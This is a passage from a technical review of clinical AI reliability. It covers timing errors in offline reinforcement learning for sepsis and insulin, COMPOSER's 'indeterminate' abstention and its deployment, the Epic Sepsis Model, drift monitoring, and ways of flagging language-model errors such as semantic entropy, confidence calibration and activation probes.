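- Windowing creates histories that never happened. It averages a dangerous high and a dangerous low into a normal value, merges separate decisions into one and can reverse cause and effect.
- Regular steps give the algorithm a false idea of how often it can act. A policy trained to expect a decision every ten minutes may choose a high insulin rate that is safe for ten minutes and harmful if it runs for two hours.
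- Errors accumulate when decisions are more frequent. If the data treat a two-hour infusion as twelve separate decisions, the policy has twelve chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can lead to a situation that was rare in the training data.

The experiments did not test these mechanisms separately. The first matters most for sepsis research, where four-hour averages are standard, while the other two mainly explain the results with ten-minute decisions.

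Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural timings and giving the algorithm the duration of each decision. The value of a decision then becomes r + γ^Δt × V(s′), where r is the reward collected while the decision was in force, Δt is its duration and V(s′) is the value of the next state. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per ten-minute step, the algorithm would multiply the value of the next state by 0.99 after ten minutes and by 0.94 after an hour.

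The 60% figure should not be applied to sepsis. The simulated doctor made decisions at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates. The simulator also recorded only a few variables, so averaging may have removed more of the useful information than it would in a full hospital record. The policies trained on four-hour windows had to make decisions at least every two hours, and the study did not test them at four-hour intervals. Part of the loss may come from making them decide more often than they were trained to.

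### Shorter time steps for sepsis

Shortening the windows would be a simpler remedy. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, using the correct pairing throughout. To compare the policies on the same test data, they translated doses between time scales, for example by counting a four-hour policy's recommendation as four identical one-hour recommendations.

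They conclude that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the best and most stable overall, but the differences were small. Survival earned 100 points and death earned none, so the doctors' score of 94.1 is the percentage of patients who survived. On one-hour test data, the main set of policies scored as follows.

| Policy's time step | Estimated value (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
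|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5 to 97.9) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 (94.1 to 98.0) | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (94.0 to 99.4) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (91.6 to 96.4) | 50 |

The four-hour policy had the highest estimate, but that estimate was based on the fewest patients, and the intervals overlap. On four-hour test data, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. When Sun and Tang changed how the algorithm modelled the doctors' decisions during training, the eight-hour policy had the highest estimate on one-hour data.

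Shorter steps also make evaluation harder, because a patient's history is less likely to match a policy when there are more decisions to match. The test set contained about 2,750 stays, but the effective sample size was about 50 with one-hour steps and more than 300 with eight-hour steps. The comparison also relies on the kind of evaluation that failed in the insulin study. It gives little support for any particular step size in sepsis. A simulated trial with vasopressors would be more informative.

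### Raising lactate and watching the dose

In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested learned policies by changing measurements in patients' records and checking whether the recommended treatment moved in the direction that guidelines suggest. They presented this audit at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026.

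They trained two models on MIMIC-III. The first, a Medical Decision Transformer, predicts the doctors' next doses from the patient's measurements and earlier doses. The second, their own design, receives no earlier doses and is meant to improve on the doctors' decisions. The first model looked better on the usual measures. It reproduced the doctors' doses much more closely (mean squared error 0.0098 against 0.0742), and its estimated value was slightly higher (65.3 against 63.4).

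For the main test, Ren and Liao set every test patient's lactate to the same level, left all other measurements unchanged and recorded the average recommended treatment. They did this at 15 levels, from low to extremely high. High lactate can be a sign that tissues are getting too little oxygen, and guidelines recommend using it to direct resuscitation. As lactate increased, the second model's recommended treatment rose steadily, by about 10% in total. The first model's fell by about 15% at moderate to high lactate and partly recovered at the highest levels.

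The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in vasopressor dose, but the test measured fluid and vasopressor together. In a separate test of vasopressors alone, the second model raised the dose more steeply as blood pressure fell if heart rate and lactate were also getting worse, while the first model responded almost identically whether or not they were. On MIMIC-IV records, the first model recommended less vasopressor for the patients whose blood pressure, heart rate and lactate were all worse.

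Ren and Liao attribute the failure to end-of-life care. When doctors and families decide to stop life support, staff withdraw vasopressors while lactate is often still rising, and the records the team used do not label these decisions. A model that imitates the records could therefore learn to treat the sickest patients less. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it. One test would be to remove patients who died soon after their vasopressors stopped and retrain the model. The team also used four-hour steps and based its data preparation on the AI Clinician's, so a timing error could have contributed.

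The test can also be misleading. It holds lactate at an extreme level for up to 24 hours without changing blood pressure or earlier doses. Few real patients look like that, so a strange recommendation for one may matter little in practice. The lactate and blood pressure results also come from a single training run of each model.

### Finding such faults before use

The pairing error is easiest to find in the code that prepares the data. A reviewer can list the times of one patient's measurements and doses and confirm that every measurement in a summary comes before the treatment paired with it. Software can repeat this check for all patients. For laboratory results, the check should use the time when doctors received them instead of the recorded sample time. But it would miss the distortion in the windowed insulin data, because that distortion comes from averaging and each summary does come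 before its treatment.

Developers can detect that second problem in a simulator by comparing a policy's estimated performance with its actual performance. The simulator has to generate records with natural timings, and developers have to prepare those records as they usually would. A simulator built from records already divided into time windows could reproduce the same errors as if they were facts about patients.

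Tests of direction require only access to the finished model. In the norepinephrine example, a model trained on the wrong pairing would recommend no drug at a pressure of 62 and 0.15 at 72, so a tester who lowered the pressure would see the dose fall. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a dose can move in the right direction and still be far too high or too low. Ren and Liao therefore call their audit a safety screen and say that models that pass still need prospective clinical validation.

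## COMPOSER: a sepsis alarm that declines to judge unfamiliar patients

A model that passes every check before use can still fail on patients who differ from those in its training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. It can arise when a model moves to another hospital, a new disease appears or staff change how often they order a test. According to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a widely used sepsis algorithm produced more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which probably disrupted care or wasted rapid response teams' time.

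COMPOSER, a sepsis alarm developed at the University of California San Diego, checks whether a patient resembles those it learned from. If the patient does not, it labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a risk score. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) presented the system in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*.

### From measurements to a risk score

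Every hour, COMPOSER takes in 34 vital signs and laboratory results, such as heart rate and lactate, and six other facts, such as age and time in hospital. It also uses the recent trend in each measurement. If staff have not repeated a measurement, the system keeps the last value but gives it less weight as it ages. The weight is

2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and the system learns a separate α for each variable. With α = 1, a new value has full weight and a day-old value has a weight of 0.54. The system expresses each value as a distance from the average in the training data, so a lower weight moves an old measurement towards that average.

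Testing habits differ between hospitals, so a model that treated frequent testing as a sign of sepsis might fail at another hospital. The developers designed the weights to account for a measurement's age without letting the model rely on how often staff test.

A neural network condenses the weighted values into 40 numbers. COMPOSER compares these with two stored collections from the training data, one of hours labelled septic and one of other hours. If the new hour resembles neither collection, COMPOSER outputs "indeterminate". Otherwise, a second network calculates a risk score from 0 to 1. The alarm thresholds, 0.561 in intensive care and 0.414 in the emergency department, were chosen to catch 80% of septic hours in the training data.

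### Ranking a new patient among stored ones

The comparison uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new case among earlier ones, called calibration cases. The analyst first chooses a measure of how unusual a case is. The p-value is then

p = (number of calibration cases at least as unusual + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration cases and the added ones count the new case itself.

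Suppose each of COMPOSER's collections held 99 cases. If 3 septic cases are at least as unusual as the new patient, the p-value for the septic collection is 4/100 = 0.04. If 11 non-septic cases are at least as unusual, the p-value for the non-septic collection is 12/100 = 0.12. COMPOSER accepts a patient when either p-value is above 0.05, so it would give this patient a risk score. If only 2 non-septic cases were at least as unusual, the second p-value would be 0.03 and the patient would be indeterminate.

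COMPOSER measures how unusual a patient is by the angles between the patient's 40 numbers and those of the stored cases (cosine similarity). This ignores size, so a patient whose numbers were all ten times as large would look just as familiar. The published formula also omits both added 1s, which makes little difference when there are many stored cases.

### What the guarantee covers

If a new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often the new case is set aside. With 99 calibration cases, the new case has at most a 5% chance of ranking among the five most unusual of the 100. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore set aside at most 5% of such new cases on average.

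The guarantee limits how often the test rejects familiar cases. It does not ensure that the test will detect unfamiliar ones or that the risk score for an accepted patient is right, and it does not give a probability for an individual patient. After a distribution shift, new cases are not exchangeable with the stored ones, so the guarantee no longer holds. COMPOSER treats a low p-value as a sign of a shift, but p-values can stay high after one.

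A method can meet its target on average and still fail seriously for one group of patients. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction in its more common form, which gives each patient a set of outcomes that the model cannot rule out. They used records from the first day of intensive care to predict death, and aimed for sets that contained the true outcome 90% of the time. In a database of many American hospitals, one model's sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Because few patients die, a model can come close to 90% by predicting survival for nearly everyone.

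When You et al. calibrated the sets separately by outcome and predicted risk, the sets contained death for 90.8% of the patients who died. But for 63.7% of all patients, the sets then contained both outcomes, which gives a doctor no information about whether the patient will die. Averages can also hide differences between hospitals. If the sets are right for 95% of patients at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the combined figure is 90%.

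### The 2021 validation

Shashikumar and colleagues used data from 515,720 patients in San Diego and at Emory University Hospital in Atlanta to train and test COMPOSER, but trained it only on San Diego patients. They counted an alarm as correct if it occurred within the 48 hours before sepsis began, and silenced the system for six hours after each alarm.

| Test group | Patients | AUROC | Share of alarms that were right |
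|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego intensive care | 3,406 | 0.953 | 38.0% |
| San Diego intensive care, later period | 3,596 | 0.953 | 35.5% |
| Emory intensive care | 45,812 | 0.925 | 24.3% |
| San Diego emergency | 19,807 | 0.945 | 20.1% |
| San Diego emergency, later period | 19,945 | 0.940 | 20.8% |
| Emory emergency | 330,299 | 0.938 | 13.4% |

Discrimination remained good at the new hospital, but a smaller share of alarms were correct there, partly because a smaller proportion of hours were septic.

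Across all groups, COMPOSER marked about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours as indeterminate. In intensive care, it marked 12.4% to 13.9% of septic hours this way. If those hours had been exchangeable with the stored septic cases, the figure should have been 5% or less, even in the test patients from San Diego. The developers selected the stored cases by how much data was missing and how badly the model had misjudged them, not at random. They chose the limits that gave the best results, with extra weight on catching sepsis. This may work well in practice, but the 5% threshold no longer has its usual guarantee.

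A median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis had no chance of an alarm because all their septic hours were indeterminate. That would be about 87 of the 7,913 patients with sepsis in the Emory intensive care group.

In intensive care at Emory, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, or about one every 70 minutes in a 20-bed unit. That was about 85% fewer than the 0.296 raised by an ordinary neural network. In the emergency department, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer.

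These reductions may be smaller than they seem. The paper reports that 23.0% of the ordinary network's alarms in Emory intensive care were right, almost the same as COMPOSER's 24.3%. But with 3% of hours septic, a sensitivity of 80% and the network's reported specificity of 67%, only about 7% of its alarms should have been right. Alarms may have been counted differently for the 23.0% figure and the specificity, but the paper does not explain the mismatch. COMPOSER also weights old measurements differently from the ordinary network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention. Running COMPOSER with and without its familiarity check would isolate that effect.

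### Familiar patients with wrong scores

COMPOSER can still make a wrong inference about a patient it classifies as familiar. Every false alarm in the validation concerned such a patient, and in intensive care 62% to 76% of alarms were false. About half of all false alarms concerned patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as an infection without organ failure or a need for vasopressors. Some of these alarms may have been useful even though they were wrong about sepsis.

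COMPOSER also missed sepsis in familiar patients. Among intensive care patients with sepsis, between 7.7% and 8.7% had no alarm during their septic hours, but only about 1% had all those hours set aside. Most of the missed patients must therefore have had hours that COMPOSER accepted and scored too low.

Conversely, many unfamiliar patients would have been easy to judge correctly. Septic hours made up about 3% of the total in Emory intensive care, and COMPOSER labeled them indeterminate about half as often as other hours. About 1.5% of the indeterminate hours would then have been septic, so always answering "no sepsis" would have been right for more than 98% of them. The indeterminate label would have low positive predictive value and low sensitivity as an error flag.

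The label could still be useful if staff could see why a case was unfamiliar. Shashikumar and colleagues say it is unclear how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from one with a low score. They suggest separating out cases with a lot of missing data, so that staff could order more tests for them.

### The deployment in two emergency departments

COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's score passed the threshold, a nurse who opened the chart saw an alert listing the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that no infection was suspected, that treatment was in progress, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last reply for more than half of the alerts. Each nurse received only 1.65 alerts per month on average.

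Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 in the five months after it. After the launch, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model fitted to the earlier months predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, so the estimated reduction was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). After the launch, 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended early sepsis treatments and tests, compared with a predicted 48.4% without COMPOSER.

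Mortality had been 10.3% before the launch, so the unadjusted fall was only 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. More than half of the estimated benefit depends on a model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. That prediction is plausible, because the months after the launch were mostly winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse, and the model adjusted for season, severity and COVID-19. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

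The alerts may have changed who counted as having sepsis. The study's definition required a blood culture and several days of antibiotics, both of which an alert can prompt. The departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis per day before the launch and 7.9 after it. If some of the additional patients were mildly ill, mortality among patients with sepsis would fall even if the alerts saved no one. But the increase may also reflect the season, and average severity at onset was similar in both periods.

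Even if the whole reduction was real, the study could not show that abstention caused it. Both departments received the complete package at once, including the alarm, staff training, regular feedback and a quick way for nurses to message doctors. The study had no comparison group that used the same alarm without the "indeterminate" label, and no department that went without COMPOSER during the same months. It also left out patients who never had sepsis, who should benefit most from fewer false alarms. A trial could randomly assign patients to versions of COMPOSER with and without abstention, and compare false alarms, missed sepsis and deaths.

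### Reading the notes when a score is borderline

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, a version of COMPOSER with an added language model that reads clinical notes. If the risk score is above 0.75, the system sends an alert directly. For scores from 0.5 to 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs such as fever, confusion or a suspected bacterial infection. A separate calculator uses these signs to rank severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The system sends an alert if sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

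In past records, the share of alerts that were correct rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity barely changed (72.9% to 72.1%). In a six-week test on 754 new emergency visits, with the alerts hidden from staff, 58.2% of alerts were correct. But the method of counting favoured the new system. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was anywhere in the top five, whereas an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first, so some false alarms could go uncounted.

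A borderline score also does not mean that the patient is unfamiliar. COMPOSER can classify a patient as familiar and still give a score of 0.6, because some similar patients had sepsis and others did not. More information can help in such cases. The language model does not help when a familiar patient has sepsis but scores 0.2.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model has no comparable test for unfamiliar patients. The hospital record company Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations in which the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

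The 2021 COMPOSER study compared COMPOSER with Epic's model at San Diego. In intensive care, COMPOSER gave 78% fewer false alarms than Epic's model (0.029 per patient-hour against 0.132). In the emergency department, the false alarm rates were almost equal, at 0.047 and 0.050, but a larger share of Epic's alarms were correct (35.9% against 20.8%).

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

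With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

The new version does have a simple form of abstention. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Staff can easily understand this rule, but it doesn't cover patients who are unusual in other ways. Another drawback is that between 9.8% and 30.1% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to leave them out of the accuracy figures.

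Performance was weaker in intensive care. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently at a group of Massachusetts hospitals. Its AUROC for sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Moving to a new hospital does not fully explain this gap, because the team had trained the model on the group's own patients. Intensive care patients often have failing organs and abnormal measurements for other reasons, which makes sepsis harder to distinguish even in familiar patients.

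### Abstaining when a model is uncertain

Many other systems abstain when the model's predicted probability is close to 50%. This works only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested this on models that identify 25 conditions from intensive care records and chest X-rays. Their main model had an average AUROC of 0.739 when it judged every patient. Its AUROC on the patients it still judged when allowed to abstain, averaged over different levels of abstention, was 0.705. Abstention made the results worse because the model was often confident when wrong and uncertain when right, particularly for rare conditions.

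Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average with abstention to 0.764. A standard correction that rescales the probabilities left that average at 0.705, because rescaling does not change which cases the model is most uncertain about.

A system can also look accurate by declining to judge many patients. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) compared models on intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV. At one threshold, the model with the lowest false positive rate abstained on 47.6% of patients, and that rate counted only the patients it judged.

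Distribution shift makes this kind of abstention less reliable. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested it on increasingly distorted photographs and on tissue slides from a new hospital. As the shift grew, the models became more confident in wrong answers, and the cases they still answered were no longer the easy ones. Neither test involved intensive care, but the same danger applies to any system that relies on a model's own confidence to detect unfamiliar data. COMPOSER avoids part of this problem by comparing patients directly, but the comparison still uses the 40 numbers from its own network.

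Doctors may also respond to an abstention in unexpected ways. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians vignettes about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians made 62% of treatment decisions correctly without AI and 50% when they saw wrong predictions. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician restored only part of the lost accuracy. Clinicians who saw the message also left more patients without a needed treatment than clinicians working without AI did.

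This was close to a best case for abstention, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and hid every wrong prediction. The clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the patient did not have the condition. Clinicians could interpret an "indeterminate" label on a sepsis alarm the same way.

### Monitoring a model before outcomes are known

Hospitals also need to know when a model is failing across many patients. In San Diego, a dashboard tracks whether the typical value of each input stays within its usual range, and the team checks sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. The dashboard doesn't need patient outcomes, but the changes it detects may be harmless. Shashikumar and colleagues also suggest tracking the weekly share of indeterminate cases and updating the model if that share rises.

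Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Their method, D3M, generates many slightly different versions of a model and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the original on a batch of patients. It repeats this on many batches of familiar patients to establish the normal range. In use, it raises an alarm when a new batch's highest disagreement rate exceeds nearly all of those earlier rates.

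On general medical wards, a model trained on patients admitted before 2018 remained accurate in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to older patients, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. On a smaller heart disease data set, D3M detected a harmful shift 69% of the time with batches of 50 patients, but the standard deviation between training runs was 33 percentage points. D3M has not been tested in a comparable way in intensive care, and an alarm about a batch does not identify which patients' predictions are wrong.

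Outcomes that arrive later can also be incomplete. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) used records from American intensive care units to estimate how a model from one hospital would perform at three others, when the outcome was known only for patients whom doctors had tested. It found that correcting only for differences between patients, or only for selective testing, could misrepresent the model's performance. Sepsis records can be incomplete in the same way. The definition in Wong and colleagues' study required cultures and antibiotics, so if the doctors and the model both missed a patient's sepsis, the model's prediction would be counted as correct.

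## Repeated answers: using a language model's disagreement with itself to flag errors

COMPOSER checks whether a patient is similar to stored cases from its training data. Hospitals cannot do this with a commercial language model because they have no access to its training data, but they can ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each token partly at random, so its answers to the same question can differ. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) explains why these differences can reveal errors. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question tends to answer anyway, and its arbitrary answers often contradict one another.

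### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy turns this disagreement into a number. Software asks the question several times, then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" belong together. "Pneumonia" and "septic shock caused by pneumonia" do not, because only the second implies the first. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

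H = −Σ p log p

where the sum covers all groups.

Suppose a model is asked ten times why a patient is in shock, and six answers name sepsis, three name heart failure and one names a clot in the lungs. Using natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. If all ten answers name sepsis, H is 0, even if the patient actually has heart failure. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives a real example in which a model's five answers to a question were all wrong and had the same meaning, so the entropy was zero.

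The grouping can also go wrong. Li and Du point out that the usual method can group the same answers differently depending on the order in which it compares them. If the method separates two phrasings of one diagnosis, the model looks less certain than it is.

### Filtering answers about medical images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on two OpenAI models that can read images, GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version). The test used 706 images, each with a question. 500 came from a public benchmark that asks about the type of scan, the viewing plane, the organ or the abnormality. The other 206 were hospital images for which the models had to give a diagnosis.

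Each model answered every question 15 times for the entropy calculation, and once more with little randomness to measure its accuracy. The same model then judged which answers meant the same thing. The filter withheld the answer if the entropy exceeded a limit, which was set at either 0.6 or 0.3. The team used base-10 logarithms, so the entropy in the 6–3–1 example would be 0.39 instead of 0.90. The filter would therefore give an answer to that question with the limit at 0.6, but withhold it at 0.3.

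The last two columns of this table follow from the accuracy figures and the number of questions answered.

| Model and limit | Questions answered | Accuracy | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no filter | 706 | 51.7% | None | None |
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 499 (71%) | 65.9% | 171 of 341 | 36 of 365 |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 334 (47%) | 76.3% | 262 of 341 | 110 of 365 |
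| GPT-4.1, no filter | 706 | 54.8% | None | None |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 626 (89%) | 60.4% | 71 of 319 | 9 of 387 |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 499 (71%) | 68.3% | 161 of 319 | 46 of 387 |

The paper prints 62.9% and 63.8%, which appear to be misprints for 65.9% and 68.3%. The results for the two sets of images add up to the higher figures, which also match the improvements the paper reports.

With the stricter limit, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by almost 25 percentage points, but the filter left more than half of the questions unanswered. As an error flag, the filter had a sensitivity of 77% (262 of 341) and a positive predictive value of 70% (262 of 372). The positive predictive value was high partly because GPT-4o was wrong about half the time. At the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, it would be about 12% for a model that was wrong 5% of the time.

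The same limit caught only half of GPT-4.1's errors, so a hospital would have to choose a new limit for each model. Even a limit of 0.3 is fairly lenient, because the filter would accept a question that drew nine answers for one diagnosis and six for another, which give an entropy of 0.29.

Much of the improvement came from dropping the hardest types of question. GPT-4o identified the type of scan correctly 82% of the time, and the stricter filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about scan type. GPT-4o identified abnormalities correctly only 14% of the time, and the filter kept 11 of those 125 questions. If the filter had kept the same number of questions of each type but chosen them at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 69%. Answering only the questions about scan type, plane and organ would have given 74% accuracy on 375 questions, close to the filter's 76% on 334.

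Even with the stricter filter, most answers about abnormalities were wrong. GPT-4o still answered 11 abnormality questions and got 4 right. GPT-4.1 answered 31 and got 3 right, a lower share than without the filter. Wienholt and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and say radiologists should verify any output before acting on it.

The calculation took about six seconds per question for GPT-4o, because the 15 requests could run at the same time, and cost about $0.72. Of that, $0.61 went on the 210 checks of whether one answer implied another. Five answers would need only 20 checks. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that reason before answering often produce two to four times as many tokens. Repeated sampling multiplies the cost of those extra tokens.

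*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared several measures of uncertainty on text-based clinical questions and found that semantic entropy performed best overall across the models tested, including small ones.

### Questions with a misleading pattern

Repeating a question is less useful when a model tends strongly toward the wrong answer. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions that resemble familiar medical problems but include a detail that rules out the usual answer. One question described a patient on a blood thinner who was born without a brain, and GPT-4o still gave bleeding in the brain as a possibility. In response to another, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

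Five physicians averaged 66%. The four best models scored 52% (DeepSeek-R1), 50% (DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 48% (o1). The team asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. All four models were overconfident, meaning their answers agreed more often than they were right.

Kim and colleagues also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed. DeepSeek-R1 was "confidently incorrect" on eight of them, meaning it chose the right answer in at most 4 of 15 attempts. A question can get this label even if the wrong answers differ, so semantic entropy might still have flagged some of the eight.

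These questions were designed to mislead, and the study cannot show how often such errors occur with ordinary patients. The models are also old. The study does show that a model can be consistently wrong about problems a physician would find easy.

### Stable and unstable errors

Repeated answers come from one model with the same learned associations. If the model gives three diagnoses equally often, 15 answers will almost never all agree. If it has learned a wrong association and gives the same wrong diagnosis 98% of the time, all 15 answers will agree in about 74% of cases (0.98¹⁵). Repeating the question more times would give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each diagnosis, but would not reveal that its usual diagnosis is wrong.

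In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of error on general science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 repeated answers meant the same as the original wrong answer. The table shows how well five signals distinguished errors from correct answers in four open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families.

| Signal | AUROC, unstable errors | AUROC, stable errors |
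|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Internal activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Internal activations of two models | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the stable errors, because the team selected cases where the repeated answers agreed. Every other signal also did worse on these errors, which is a more useful finding, though the last two still worked fairly well.

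Stable errors may make up a growing share of the errors that remain. In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many stable ones. Reasoning before answering may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. On graduate-level science questions, the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched rose from 65% to 77% with reasoning on. Wrong answers matched more often on all five sets of questions, but the models also made fewer errors, so reasoning was still worthwhile. None of the sets was specifically clinical.

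### Stated confidence and token probabilities

The easiest way to get a signal is to ask the model how sure it is. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) did this for 2,000 medical exam questions in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
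|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

The newer models were better calibrated than GPT-4o, but a small calibration error does not make stated confidence good for flagging errors. A model that was right 91% of the time and always stated 91% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence would not help identify which answers were wrong. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average error of 4.1 points for skin conditions and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine.

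Models often state high confidence in wrong answers. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a 2025 study using the Chinese nursing exam, found that GPT-4o stated high confidence in 67 of its 71 wrong answers and Gemini 2.0 Pro in 30 of its 32. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a 2026 study of explanations of radiology findings for patients, found that the models gave 88% of their most serious errors with high confidence, though the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone was 62%.

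Token probabilities also take little extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from American medical licensing exams. They compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen answer. For GPT-4o, tested in 2024, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability. At the best threshold, token probability flagged 87% of wrong answers and 21% of right ones. Since GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, about two-thirds of the flagged answers were correct.

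This method is easiest to apply when the answer is a multiple-choice letter. When a doctor asks an open question, the model can word the same diagnosis in many ways, so a low probability may only mean that other wordings were possible. The method also requires access to token probabilities, which the Claude and Gemini models did not provide when Bentegeac and colleagues chose their models in May 2024.

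### Signals from inside the model

While a model processes text, it produces internal numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the activations that accompany right answers from those that accompany wrong ones. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe learns from answers already marked as right or wrong, so it can detect some stable errors. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes and 0.58 for semantic entropy.

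A probe must be trained on labelled examples, and its accuracy can fall on a new subject. Tan and colleagues' probes usually detected stable errors better when training and test questions came from the same set. Hospitals also cannot see the activations of commercial models, but they can run a commercial model's answer through an open model and apply the probe to the open model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes such a system. The probe takes less than half a millisecond, and most of the computing time goes to the open model's single pass.

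There is little medical evidence for probes. *Reverse Probing* (2026) uses a model's internal states to find errors in clinical summaries. It reports finding no earlier method designed for such summaries, so it adapts eight general ones for comparison.

### Asking a different model

A second model may have learned different associations, so it can give a different answer when the first model makes a stable error, one it would keep repeating. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors.

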